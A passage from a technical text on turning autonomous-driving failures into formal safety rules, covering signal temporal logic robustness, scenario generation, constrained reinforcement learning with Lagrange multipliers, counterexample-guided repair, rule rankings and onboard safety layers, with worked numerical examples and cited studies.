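The last row keeps the rule achievable. A car at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 8.3 metres, so it can keep the required metre. It is safer to define the situations the rule covers by things the policy can't change, such as the speed limit and the position of the van, than by time to collision, which depends on how fast the policy is driving. If the rule covered only pedestrians who appear with a time to collision of at least 1.2 seconds, it would apply at 8 m/s, where the time is 1.3 seconds, but not at 10 m/s, where it is 1.04 seconds. The policy could then escape the rule by speeding. The trigger for the pedestrian matters too, because a policy could miss her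 simply by arriving late. In their closed-loop tests, Luo and colleagues therefore release her when the vehicle reaches a set position.

A rule against collisions also needs assumptions about how other vehicles behave. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, point out that a plain "do not collide" is too strict when a search algorithm controls the other vehicles, since a powerful enough algorithm can always force a crash. They suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects, or stating when the car under test should be able to avoid a collision. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit how the other vehicles can behave instead. In their motorway test, the car in front tries to make the car under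 test follow too closely, but it loses reward if it breaks the speed limit or drops below a minimum speed.

In that motorway test, the ego vehicle breaks the minimum-distance rule only when it is within 20 centimetres of the car ahead. The minimum is 4.74 metres, which could be mistaken for the gap between the cars, but Qin and colleagues measure it from front bumper to front bumper, and the car is 4.54 metres long.

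One crossing may also need several rules, and Luo and colleagues check each stage separately. Before the parked vehicle, the policy must plan to slow to 4.5 m/s or less. When the pedestrian appears, its plan must be at least a metre shorter than its plan for the same street without her. While she is in the way, the stopped car must plan to move less than half a metre in the next second. Once she has gone, the plan must cover more than 3 metres. A policy that stopped for her and never moved again would fail this last check, even though it would pass a collision test.

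### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, mainly "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until" ($U$), each with an optional time interval. Let $g$ be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the line the pedestrian is walking along, negative once the bumper has crossed it. In the situations covered, the rule is then

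$$\varphi = \Box\big(\text{appears} \Rightarrow \Box_{[0,3]}\,(g \ge 1)\big)$$

In words, whenever a pedestrian comes into view, the gap stays at 1 metre or more for the next 3 seconds.

The robustness value that guides falsification searches comes from the same formula. For the comparison $g \ge 1$ at time $t$ it is $g(t) - 1$. "Always" takes the lowest value in the interval and "eventually" takes the highest. Likewise, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. If the pedestrian appears at time 0, the robustness of the run is therefore

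$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 3} g(t) - 1$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car stops 2.7 metres short of her line, so the robustness is about +1.7. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, it travels another 3.2 metres before braking and stops 0.5 metres past the line, so the robustness is about −1.5. A car that reacts after 0.6 seconds stops 0.3 metres short. It doesn't touch her, but its robustness is −0.7 because the rule requires a one-metre gap.

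The value of −1.5 assumes that the simulator lets the car continue to its stopping point. Many simulators end the run at contact, so the smallest gap is 0 and the robustness is −1 for every collision. A search or training method that relies on robustness would then score a collision at 2 m/s the same as one at 8 m/s.

The time window matters at least as much as the tolerance. Suppose the developer had written 1 second instead of 3. One second after the pedestrian appears, the car that reacted after 0.7 seconds is still 2.7 metres from her line, so it passes the test with a robustness of +1.7, but it hits her 0.6 seconds later. A window that is too long makes the car wait after she has reached the pavement. The developer could replace the fixed window with "until she has left the lane", but the standard "until" also requires her to leave at some point, so a stationary car would fail if she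 stopped in the road for the rest of the run.

Tuncali and colleagues give an example in which the requirement's time window leaves out the start of the problem. A car with adaptive cruise control hits the car ahead at about time 4, but the requirement only covers the period after time 5. The robustness is correctly negative, at −1.0841, but the worst violation is at time 5.2446. A developer who looked only at that moment would be looking more than a second after the collision.

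According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of formalised traffic law, this measure of how well a run complies is one advantage of temporal logic over a simple pass or fail. The measure is weaker when a rule combines different quantities. Being half a metre too close and driving half a metre per second too fast both score −0.5, although nobody would call them equally dangerous. Developers can rescale each quantity, but they must then decide how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second.

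A run can also get a positive value without testing whether the policy follows the rule. If no pedestrian appears, the "if" part of the rule is never true, so the run satisfies the rule automatically. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) presents algorithms that detect it in recorded runs. A count of passed runs is therefore of little use without a count of the runs in which the trigger occurred.

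### How general should the rule be?

The narrowest constraint requires the policy to pass an exact replay of the failed run. This is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it doesn't constrain behaviour at any other timing or place, so the policy can pass by learning to brake at that spot on that street. A replay rule can also be too strict if it requires the policy to follow the reference driver's path rather than achieve the same result. A policy that slowed down before reaching the van and never had to brake hard would then fail, although it drove better.

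A rule for the whole scenario family covers a range of values, so a policy can no longer satisfy it by braking at one memorised spot. In Luo and colleagues' sealed test set, for example, pedestrians walk at 1.27 to 2.80 m/s and the vehicles that hide them are 3.66 to 13.65 metres long. But the family contains only the variations somebody thought of, so a rule about pedestrians and parked vehicles does not cover a cyclist or a hedge. If the ranges are too wide, the family also includes collisions that no driver could avoid.

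The broadest option is a general traffic rule. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates part of the British Highway Code into logic, includes rule 171: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." The rule covers every junction of its kind but doesn't define "safe", which human drivers are expected to understand. *REDriver* (2024) describes a system that corrects a vehicle's planned path while it drives. One of its examples is a Chinese regulation that requires fog lights and hazard lights on foggy days. The system's STL-based language can express the traffic laws of China and Singapore, but somebody still has to decide how thick the fog must be for the rule to apply.

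A rule generalised from one failure can be far too broad. Suppose the developer concludes from the collision behind the van that the car must stop at least a metre short of anyone who is within 2 metres of its lane. A policy that follows this rule passes the replay, and probably most of the scenario family too. Then it reaches a bus stop where six people are waiting near the kerb, and it has to stop until a bus picks them up. No variant of the original scenario would reveal the mistake, because the pedestrian steps out in all of them. The developer can find it by testing on scenarios in which nobody steps out, such as paired control scenarios or recordings of ordinary driving. A rule that competent human drivers break at every bus stop is probably too broad.

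The developer could restrict the rule to people walking towards the lane. The car could then pass the bus stop, but it might do so at full speed, a metre from a child about to run. A second rule could limit its speed there. Tuncali and colleagues use a rule against needless braking. The car may not use more than half its braking force for longer than a set time while no collision is predicted, and it may not release the brakes three times in quick succession. A policy that brakes hard at every bus stop would break this rule, but one that rolls gently to a halt would not. The prediction also assumes that everybody keeps their present speed and rate of turn, so a long, hard stop for a child still standing on the kerb would count as needless.

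*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a rule written after one failure carries over to other traffic, using Apollo, Baidu's driving software. For each of eight scenes in which Apollo broke a rule, it used robustness to find the violation and an earlier near miss in the log. It then gave pictures of both moments to a version of GPT-4, which proposed a repair. Each repair has a trigger, conditions, actions and sometimes an event that ends it. For example, Apollo might drive at 30 km/h in a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres, until it leaves the junction. Unlike a constraint, such a repair prescribes the planner's settings rather than the result it must achieve.

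Between 15% and 100% of the proposals stopped the violation, depending on the scene. Some of their content had little to do with the failure. In one scene, Apollo entered a junction on a green light and failed to give way to traffic going straight on. The published repair increases several distances whenever a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, whether or not Apollo is at a junction, and adds a second rule about red lights.

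Sun and colleagues then applied all 22 repair programs to 269 of Apollo's standard scenarios. Apollo completed 253 instead of 244, including all those it had completed before. Accidents fell from 9 to 8, and average speed rose slightly. A rule drawn from a single failure can evidently cover more situations than that failure without making the car drive too cautiously, although these programs adjusted a hand-built planner in mostly routine city traffic.

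The method's results depended on the robustness threshold used to define a near miss. Sun and colleagues tried seven thresholds on the same eight scenes and chose 15, the only one that produced a working repair for every scene. In the junction scene, lower thresholds selected a moment when Apollo was already blocking the other vehicle, while a threshold of 20 selected a moment before Apollo had begun to turn. The best threshold for new failures could well be different.

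### Generating scenarios from a rule

Developers can also do the reverse and derive tests from a written rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that have a precondition, which describes the situation, and a postcondition, which describes what the car must do in it. In its main example, the precondition is that the car is behind a bicycle at a safe distance and is later in front of it. The postcondition is that the car keeps a safe distance until it has passed the bicycle. A simulation in which the car never overtakes does not test this rule, and random traffic rarely produces the whole sequence.

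STADA proceeds in three steps:

1. It splits the precondition into all the distinct ways of meeting it. "A vehicle to the left or behind" becomes three cases: only to the left, only behind, and one in each place. Each case becomes a graph of where the road users are in relation to the ego vehicle, at the start and later. The program discards contradictory graphs, such as one with the same car both ahead and behind.
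2. For each remaining graph, it builds a starting scene and plans routes that should bring the vehicles into the required positions.
3. It runs the policy. The other vehicles slow down when they are ahead of the ego vehicle and speed up when they are behind, so that they stay close. A checker then determines whether the precondition occurred and, if it did, whether the policy met the postcondition.

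The rules use a simpler temporal logic than STL. It treats a run as a finite sequence of frames and returns only true or false, but it can express 110 of the 114 provisions in Virginia's driving code that apply to an automated driver.

Saha and colleagues tried STADA on eight of these rules, plus a loosened version of one, with two driving models in the CARLA simulator. The rules' preconditions could physically occur in 15 distinct ways, and STADA produced 12 of them with each model. Placing the same number of vehicles at random produced 2 or 3, and placing ten times as many produced 5. STADA passed 5 after 10 to 12 of its 80 simulations. Scenarios written by a language model produced the fewest, 1 or 2, but it was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and its programs compiled for only three of the eight rules.

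One precondition required two vehicles to be away from a junction in one frame and both at it in the next. At 20 frames per second, this never happened. When Saha and colleagues replaced "in the next frame" with "eventually", STADA produced the situation with both models, within 0.15 seconds for one and 0.40 seconds for the other. The loosened rule counts as one of the 12 successes. A policy could have passed the original rule indefinitely without ever being tested, because the time window was so narrow.

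Another precondition required the car to overtake a vehicle by using the opposite lane. STADA planned such routes, but neither model followed them because their training had not included the manoeuvre, so neither could break a rule about overtaking.

These figures count the situations that STADA reached, and Saha and colleagues don't report how often the models then broke the rules. All the simulations ran on one map at midday in clear weather. The evaluation is good evidence that STADA can produce the situations a rule is about, but it doesn't show that the method finds more failures.

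### Who decides what the car should have done?

The pedestrian would have been safe if the policy had reacted sooner, slowed down before the van or, with enough room, steered around her. The failed test rules out what the policy did but doesn't favour any of these alternatives. *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking road safety rules, can narrow the search by comparing safe and unsafe continuations of the same scene and locating the sequence of actions that led to the unsafe one. But the same log can fit several explanations, as Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) warn in *AutonomyLens*, a paper about drones. In their design, a language model may suggest explanations and follow-up tests, each tied to evidence in the log, but developers review them before anyone relies on them. The design is at an early stage and hasn't been evaluated yet.

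Researchers often settle the question when they program the reference driver. Luo and colleagues' driver slows to 4 m/s, about 14 km/h, before every parked vehicle that might hide somebody, even when nobody is there. They count braking as unnecessary only if the policy is more than 1 m/s slower than this driver, so a policy that passes parked vans at 14 km/h counts as driving correctly. That seems reasonable for one van on a narrow street, but on a road lined with parked vans it would mean driving at 14 km/h all the way. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much delay people will tolerate for a given reduction in risk, which can't be determined in a simulator.

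Traffic law settles some cases. The Highway Code, for instance, uses "MUST" to distinguish legal requirements from advice. Local custom complicates other cases, such as the "Pittsburgh left" mentioned by Qin and colleagues, where a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. A developer in Pittsburgh has to decide whether the car should make this turn and whether it should expect other drivers to make it.

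Whoever decides also has to check that the formula expresses the decision, and people often get this wrong. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL rules for a simple game of capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that obeyed a rule would win. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on those that allowed a losing plan, which a reviewer most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

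The result is a reason to show reviewers concrete runs along with the formula, although judging every possible plan in an unfamiliar game is probably harder than checking one rule about braking. For the pedestrian rule, the runs could include the car that stops 0.3 metres short of the pedestrian and fails, the car that brakes late but passes if the window is only 1 second long, and the car waiting at the bus stop.

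## Training a policy under constraints

After writing down a rule, the developer has to get the policy to follow it. One option is to penalize each violation during training, with a penalty that is either fixed or rises until violations are rare enough. Another is to require the policy to pass every test that earlier versions failed. The developer can also rank the rule above goals such as speed, or have a separate program on the vehicle check each action before the vehicle carries it out.

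### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed number of points from the reward for each violation. Suppose the policy earns 3 points more by passing the parked van at full speed than by slowing down, and each collision subtracts 100 points. If a pedestrian steps out in 2% of the training runs and the fast car always hits her, driving fast loses an average of 2 points to collisions but gains 3, so training favours driving fast. If she steps out in 4% of the runs, the average loss rises to 4 points, and training favours slowing down. The same penalty can therefore produce opposite behaviour, depending on how often the developer includes the scenario.

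The developer could raise the penalty to 1,000, but the policy might then crawl past every parked vehicle. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, which can be wrong in situations it has rarely met. Even a well-chosen penalty may therefore not prevent the collision.

### A limit with an adjustable penalty

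A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the rule separate from the reward. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, for example 1 if the policy breaks the rule at that step and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit. If a run ends at the first violation and costs aren't discounted, $J_C$ is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the rule. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

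The usual way to train under such a limit is to combine the two quantities using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as the price of a violation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

The policy trains to increase $\mathcal{L}$. After each round, the training program measures the violation rate and adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

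$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the policy breaks the rule in 12% of runs, the limit is 2% and the step size is 5. Then $\lambda$ rises by 5 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.5. If the violation rate then drops to 1% and stays there, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 per round, so it takes ten rounds to undo the increase.

Raising the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ changes which actions training reinforces. Suppose that, compared with the policy's average choice, keeping speed earns 2 more points of reward but adds 0.3 to the expected cost, while braking loses 1 point and reduces the expected cost by 0.4. At $\lambda = 2$, keeping speed scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and braking scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. At $\lambda = 5$, keeping speed scores 0.5 and braking scores 1. Training favors braking once $\lambda$ passes about 4.3, a threshold that nobody has to calculate in advance.

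*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training models that turn camera images and instructions into actions, uses a multiplier because results with a fixed penalty depend heavily on the chosen weight. It also puts reward and cost on comparable scales before combining them.

The update comes with a guarantee, though a limited one. Each round changes $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(J_C - d)$, because the cut-off at zero can only push it up. Adding up $K$ rounds gives

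$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{C,k} - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If the multiplier $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 10 over 200 rounds with a step size of 5, the average violation rate over those rounds exceeds the limit by at most one percentage point. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for noisy measurements and concludes that the long-run average meets the limit as long as the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But this average covers every version of the policy produced during training, and the one version a developer uses may be above the limit.

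In Lagrangian methods, the violation rate tends to swing. The multiplier keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, so by the time they no longer do, it is too high and the policy has become overcautious. The multiplier then drifts down until violations return. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports such swings for two Lagrangian methods used to control connected vehicles. The fast-growing multiplier enlarged the training updates, and the policies also behaved unstably in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which put a real vehicle among simulated traffic. The comparison used only one training run per method, so it is better evidence that the swings occur than of their usual size.

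Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The plain update responds to the accumulated excess of past violations. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast that excess is changing, so the penalty can fall as soon as violations do. This reduced the swings and gave the best results of the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, it gives the developer more settings to tune, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that it frequently does no better than the plain update.

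Before each update, Constrained Policy Optimization estimates how the change would affect both the reward and the constrained quantity, and it looks for a small step that keeps that quantity within the limit. This avoids the need for a slowly adjusted penalty weight, but the method is harder to program. The estimates are also approximate, so the policy can still exceed the limit.

### How an average hides a test that always fails

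A limit on the average violation rate does not limit how often the policy fails any single scenario. In a suite of 280 scenarios run equally often, a policy could fail five of them every time and still have a violation rate of 1.8%, within a limit of 2%. The van scenario could be one of the five. Worse, the multiplier falls whenever the rate is below the limit, so the constraint's penalty for failing these five scenarios gradually disappears.

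A limit of zero would rule this out in theory, but $\lambda$ could then never fall, and a single unavoidable collision in the training set would raise it in every round, making the policy more and more cautious on every street. Checking that scenarios are solvable is therefore even more important when they serve as constraints than when they are only practice problems.

The developer can give each scenario family its own limit and multiplier. Good results at junctions then can't offset collisions behind vans, but the average within a family can still hide a variant that always fails. At the extreme, each state $s$ has its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to estimate the multipliers. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this approach, called feasible actor-critic, for driving.

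The multipliers can also help diagnose where a policy fails. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a multiplier of zero means the state is safe, and a finite value means the policy is at the limit of the constraint. A value above a set threshold counts as infinite, meaning the policy can't satisfy the constraint from that state. A very high value may therefore indicate an unavoidable collision, but it may also mean the policy hasn't learned the solution yet.

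Zhang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones. But a network that sets a multiplier for each state is hard to train. It may assign large multipliers to safe states that resemble dangerous ones. As the policy changes and training visits other states, it can also stop assigning large multipliers to states that still need them. To address this, they add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting, and train the network to match a calculated target for each state. In their experiments, this gave higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods. Their proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the network can represent them exactly and that the optimisation problem is well-behaved, conditions that a large driving policy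 is unlikely to meet.

### Rules written as small programs

Someone still has to turn each rule into a cost that a computer can calculate. Two studies from 2022 used scenario-based programming, in which engineers build software from many small programs, called scenarios, that each describe one wanted or unwanted behaviour. These scenarios are not traffic situations. At each step, every program lists the actions it requests and blocks, and the system carries out an action that at least one program requests and none blocks. In a standard example, one program requests three additions of hot water to a tank and another requests three of cold. Engineers can keep the temperature steady by adding a third program that makes the two alternate, without changing either of them.

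During reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions while the programs run alongside it. If the policy picks an action that a program blocks, training records a violation. This lets an engineer add a rule in a few lines of ordinary code without rewriting the reward.

In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) gave their policy a fixed penalty for each violation. The policy controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and the rule forbade a third speed increase in a row, so that the computer would leave capacity for others. Trained without the penalty, the policy broke the rule in 9–11% of steps. With a penalty of 4.5 points, it broke the rule in 0.34% of steps and eventually earned a similar reward, but it needed about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000. With penalties below 2 points the policy ignored the rule,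 and with penalties of 10 points or more it failed to learn its main task.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed penalty with Lagrange multipliers, one per rule. A small wheeled robot had to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and the target's direction and distance. It could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. The rules prohibited turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees in one direction, and turning when the target was straight ahead and the way was clear. Each multiplier weighted the number of times the policy broke that rule in a run.

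The standard Lagrangian method reduced violations, but the robot often failed to reach its target. Corsi and colleagues therefore started the multipliers at zero, waited until the robot succeeded in more than 60% of recent runs, and then adjusted the multipliers slowly. They also capped the multipliers' combined weight at the reward's weight. The success rate then settled at about 95%, compared with 87% for training without rules, and the three unwanted behaviours almost disappeared, down from about 13, 3 and 17 occurrences per run. However, the cap limits the penalty for a violation, so enough reward can still outweigh a rule.

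The researchers then used a verification program to check whether any possible input could make a network break a rule. They checked 60 networks trained with rules and 60 trained without, all with success rates of at least 85%, and allowed up to 36 hours per check.

| Rule | Trained without rules: can break it | Trained with rules: can break it | Trained with rules: proved never to break it | Trained with rules: no answer in time |
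|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | 51 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Training with the rules clearly helped. But 22 of the 60 networks could still turn back and forth for some input, although this behavior had almost disappeared from their runs on average. The program considers every combination of readings, so some of those inputs may never occur in practice. The checks also took a lot of computation even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and driving policies are far larger.

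### One constraint for each known failure

If averages can hide failures, a developer can constrain the failures individually. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose an algorithm for this. A counterexample is a starting state from which the current policy ends up somewhere unsafe. The algorithm collects counterexamples in a set $S^c$ and solves

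$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[G(s_0, \pi_\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } s_0 \in S^c$$

Here $G$ is the discounted reward of a run that starts in $s_0$. The average of $G$ covers all permitted starting states, so the policy still has to drive well outside the counterexamples. $V$ is the lowest robustness value at any moment of the run. Each counterexample has its own constraint, so a wide margin in one test can't make up for a collision in another.

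This problem is hard to solve directly. Finding $V$ takes a full simulation for every candidate policy. Training would also have to trace the effect of each parameter through every decision in the run, and over many steps the calculated effect can grow out of control. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to predict $V$ from the starting state. But if the critic wrongly rates a failing state as safe, the constraint looks satisfied and the policy has no reason to change. So the algorithm repairs both networks:

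1. Search for counterexamples and add them to $S^c$.
2. Train the critic until it gives a negative value to every state in $S^c$ from which the current policy fails.
3. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic's value is at least zero for every state in $S^c$.
4. Simulate the policy from every state in $S^c$. If it still fails from any of them, return to step 2.
5. Search again, and stop if the search finds no new counterexamples.

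The repair in steps 2 to 4 can bring back a failure it had already fixed. Suppose the original policy brakes too late for the pedestrian. The critic learns that this is unsafe, and the next policy brakes early but swerves into a parked car. If the critic then trains only on the swerving policy's failures, it may stop rating late braking as unsafe. Training against this critic can then return the policy to its original parameters. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

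The algorithm guarantees a safe policy only if it terminates and its search is complete, meaning that the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A search that only tries many scenarios, like the falsification methods used on driving policies, isn't complete, so the policy may still fail somewhere even if the search finds nothing. The algorithm may also never terminate, since one unavoidable collision in $S^c$ would keep the repair going forever. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the simulated world, which the algorithm assumes is deterministic.

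The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how well the joint repair works. Ji and Filieri (2023) tested a related idea in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, though on three grid worlds and a simulated Mars rover. Their program groups the states visited so far into a map of safe and unsafe regions. When failures become too frequent, it extracts small parts of the map where the policy is likely to fail and trains the policy on them, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state.

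Over ten runs per task, the share of safe runs during training rose from 30% to 57% on one grid, from 34% to 44% on an icy one, from 55% to 69% on a grid with continuous positions, and from 68% to 78% for the rover. Rewards rose slightly on the grids but fell from 0.95 to 0.86 for the rover. These results show that counterexamples can make learning safer, but they don't test separate constraints, because the method only penalises failures. They also describe behaviour during training, not the behaviour of the finished policy.

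### Ranking the rules

Rules can also conflict. Suppose one plan stays in its lane but passes 0.4 metres from the pedestrian when the rule requires 1 metre, and another crosses the centre line by 0.5 metres on an otherwise empty road to keep the full metre. With weights of 1 for clearance and 2 for the line, the first plan has a penalty of 0.6 and the second a penalty of 1, so minimising the weighted sum selects the plan that passes too close to the pedestrian. If clearance ranks above the centre line, the second plan is better whatever the weights.

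A rulebook expresses such rankings formally. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), each rule gives a plan a score for how badly the plan violates it, with zero for full compliance, and the rulebook states which rules take priority over others. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less. Rules can have equal rank, which allows ordinary weighted sums, or form a single list from most to least important. Two rules can also have no ranking between them, so some plans can't be compared. Leaving rules unranked accurately reflects cases where nobody has decided which matters more, but training still needs some way to choose between the plans.

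*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks three traffic rules, with the one most closely tied to collisions first and the one about traffic efficiency last. It also shows that a ranking can't help a planner that considers only the next few seconds. Such a planner may comply with every rule until it is so close to a traffic sign that every remaining path breaks a rule.

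Developers can adjust the order of the rules using human judgements. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from an expert's ranking, swaps pairs of rule groups, and measures whether the new ranking better matches people's preferences in a given driving context. A more cautious version swaps only neighbouring groups. Both versions produced rankings that matched people's preferences significantly better than the original did, but people may prefer pleasant driving to safe driving.

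Under a strict ranking that puts clearance first, even one extra centimetre of clearance justifies any delay, and the safest plan may be to stay parked. The top rules therefore need a threshold at which they count as fully satisfied, so that lower-ranked goals can influence the plan.

### RefineDrive

Sun, Luo and colleagues (*RefineDrive*, 2026) combined a ranking of this kind with training on a policy's own failures. Their policy, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, plans four seconds ahead from a front camera image, the vehicle's state and its recent path. After imitation training, they ran it on NAVSIM's training scenes and collected every plan that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. They kept the test scenes for evaluation.

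The simulator diagnoses each failure. For a collision, the diagnosis gives the time, the type of object and its position, including where it appears in the camera image. If the plan leaves the road, the diagnosis gives the time and the side. The program discards a collision example if it can't reliably locate the object in the image, because the model would otherwise have to generate an explanation involving an object that isn't visible in the image.

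The program also looks for a correction, a safe path as close as possible to the failed one. It groups recorded human paths by shape and first searches the group most similar to the failed plan. Each candidate must avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep a safe time to collision in the scene where the failure happened. If the program finds no such path within its search limit, the failure gets no correction. The policy then trains to produce the diagnosis and the correction from the scene and the failed plan. It does this only in training, and in the final tests it plans directly from the scene.

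Reinforcement learning follows, using group relative policy optimisation, which reinforces the better of several attempts at a scene. The reward for a plan is

$$R = 2F + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}F\right)S + \tfrac{1}{4}\,F\,P$$

$F$ is 1 if the plan passes all three safety checks and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a safety score between 0 and 1 that increases with the distance to obstacles and the road edge, the time to collision, and the time until any violation. $P$ is progress, also between 0 and 1. An unsafe plan therefore scores between 0 and 1 and a safe one between 2 and 2.75, so progress can never lift an unsafe plan above a safe one. Progress counts for little even among safe plans: a vehicle that stays put with a perfect safety score would get 2.5, while one that makes full progress with a safety score of 0.4 would get 2.45.

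The safety score also lets the policy learn from scenes where every attempt fails, because the attempts no longer all receive the same reward. A plan that crashes later or only just leaves the road scores higher than a worse one.

The table shows the published results on the test scenes, with the PDM score in the last column.

| Training after imitation | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
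|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Corrections, then PDM score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Corrections without diagnosis, then layered reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Original human path as correction, then layered reward | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
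| Full method | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The full method raised the PDM score by four points, to 91.7. The next best system in the comparison, DriveMA, scored 91.2. The policy improved mainly by staying on the road and making more progress, while its collision score rose only from 98.6 to 98.7. Training on the PDM score itself produced the same progress but lowered the scores for collisions and time to collision.

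The layered reward alone did not protect against collisions. Without the corrections, the collision score fell to 97.8, below the score of the policy trained only by imitation, even though the reward ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one. That ranking applies to single plans, while training maximises the average reward over many. Since leaving the road and hitting another vehicle both set $F$ to 0, a policy that leaves the road less often can have a few more collisions without lowering its average reward. A separate limit on collisions would address this trade-off directly.

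The corrections seem to work because they change little. Sun and colleagues built 32,650 pairs of training examples. Both examples in a pair had the same failure and diagnosis, but one used the nearby correction as its target and the other used the path the human driver actually took. The human paths had a higher average PDM score, 95.8 compared with 95.4. Yet before reinforcement learning, the policy trained on nearby corrections scored 88.6, and the policy trained on human paths scored 88.2. After reinforcement learning, the overall scores were almost equal, but the policy trained on nearby corrections had better safety scores and made less progress. Removing the diagnosis lowered the overall score by 0.3 points before reinforcement learning and 0.4 points after it. Such small differences are weak evidence, because the study doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

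On the original test scenes, the policy scored 89.4 on the extended measure from NAVSIM's second version, slightly below another system, DriveFine, which scored 89.7. All these scores are for single four-second plans, not closed-loop driving.

Another way to use failures is to train the policy to keep away from them. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) couldn't easily collect varied failures from their own policy, because its eight plans for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average. They instead searched a library of 16,000 paths for unsafe ones that ran between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human path on average. If an unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the human path, training penalises any plan that comes within 0.72 metres of the unsafe one, so copying the human exactly is never penalised. The method,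 NegWAM, scored 40.4 on NAVSIM's hard scenes, a relative gain of 4.1% over the best comparable system. It also scored 30.6 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator it had not trained in, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM, a similar model.

### Checking actions on the vehicle

Since training can't rule out violations, a developer can add a separate program that checks the policy's output while the vehicle drives, as Waymo does with its onboard validation layer. In the version described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, this safety layer changes the policy's action as little as possible:

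$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - \pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{c}(s,a) \le d$$

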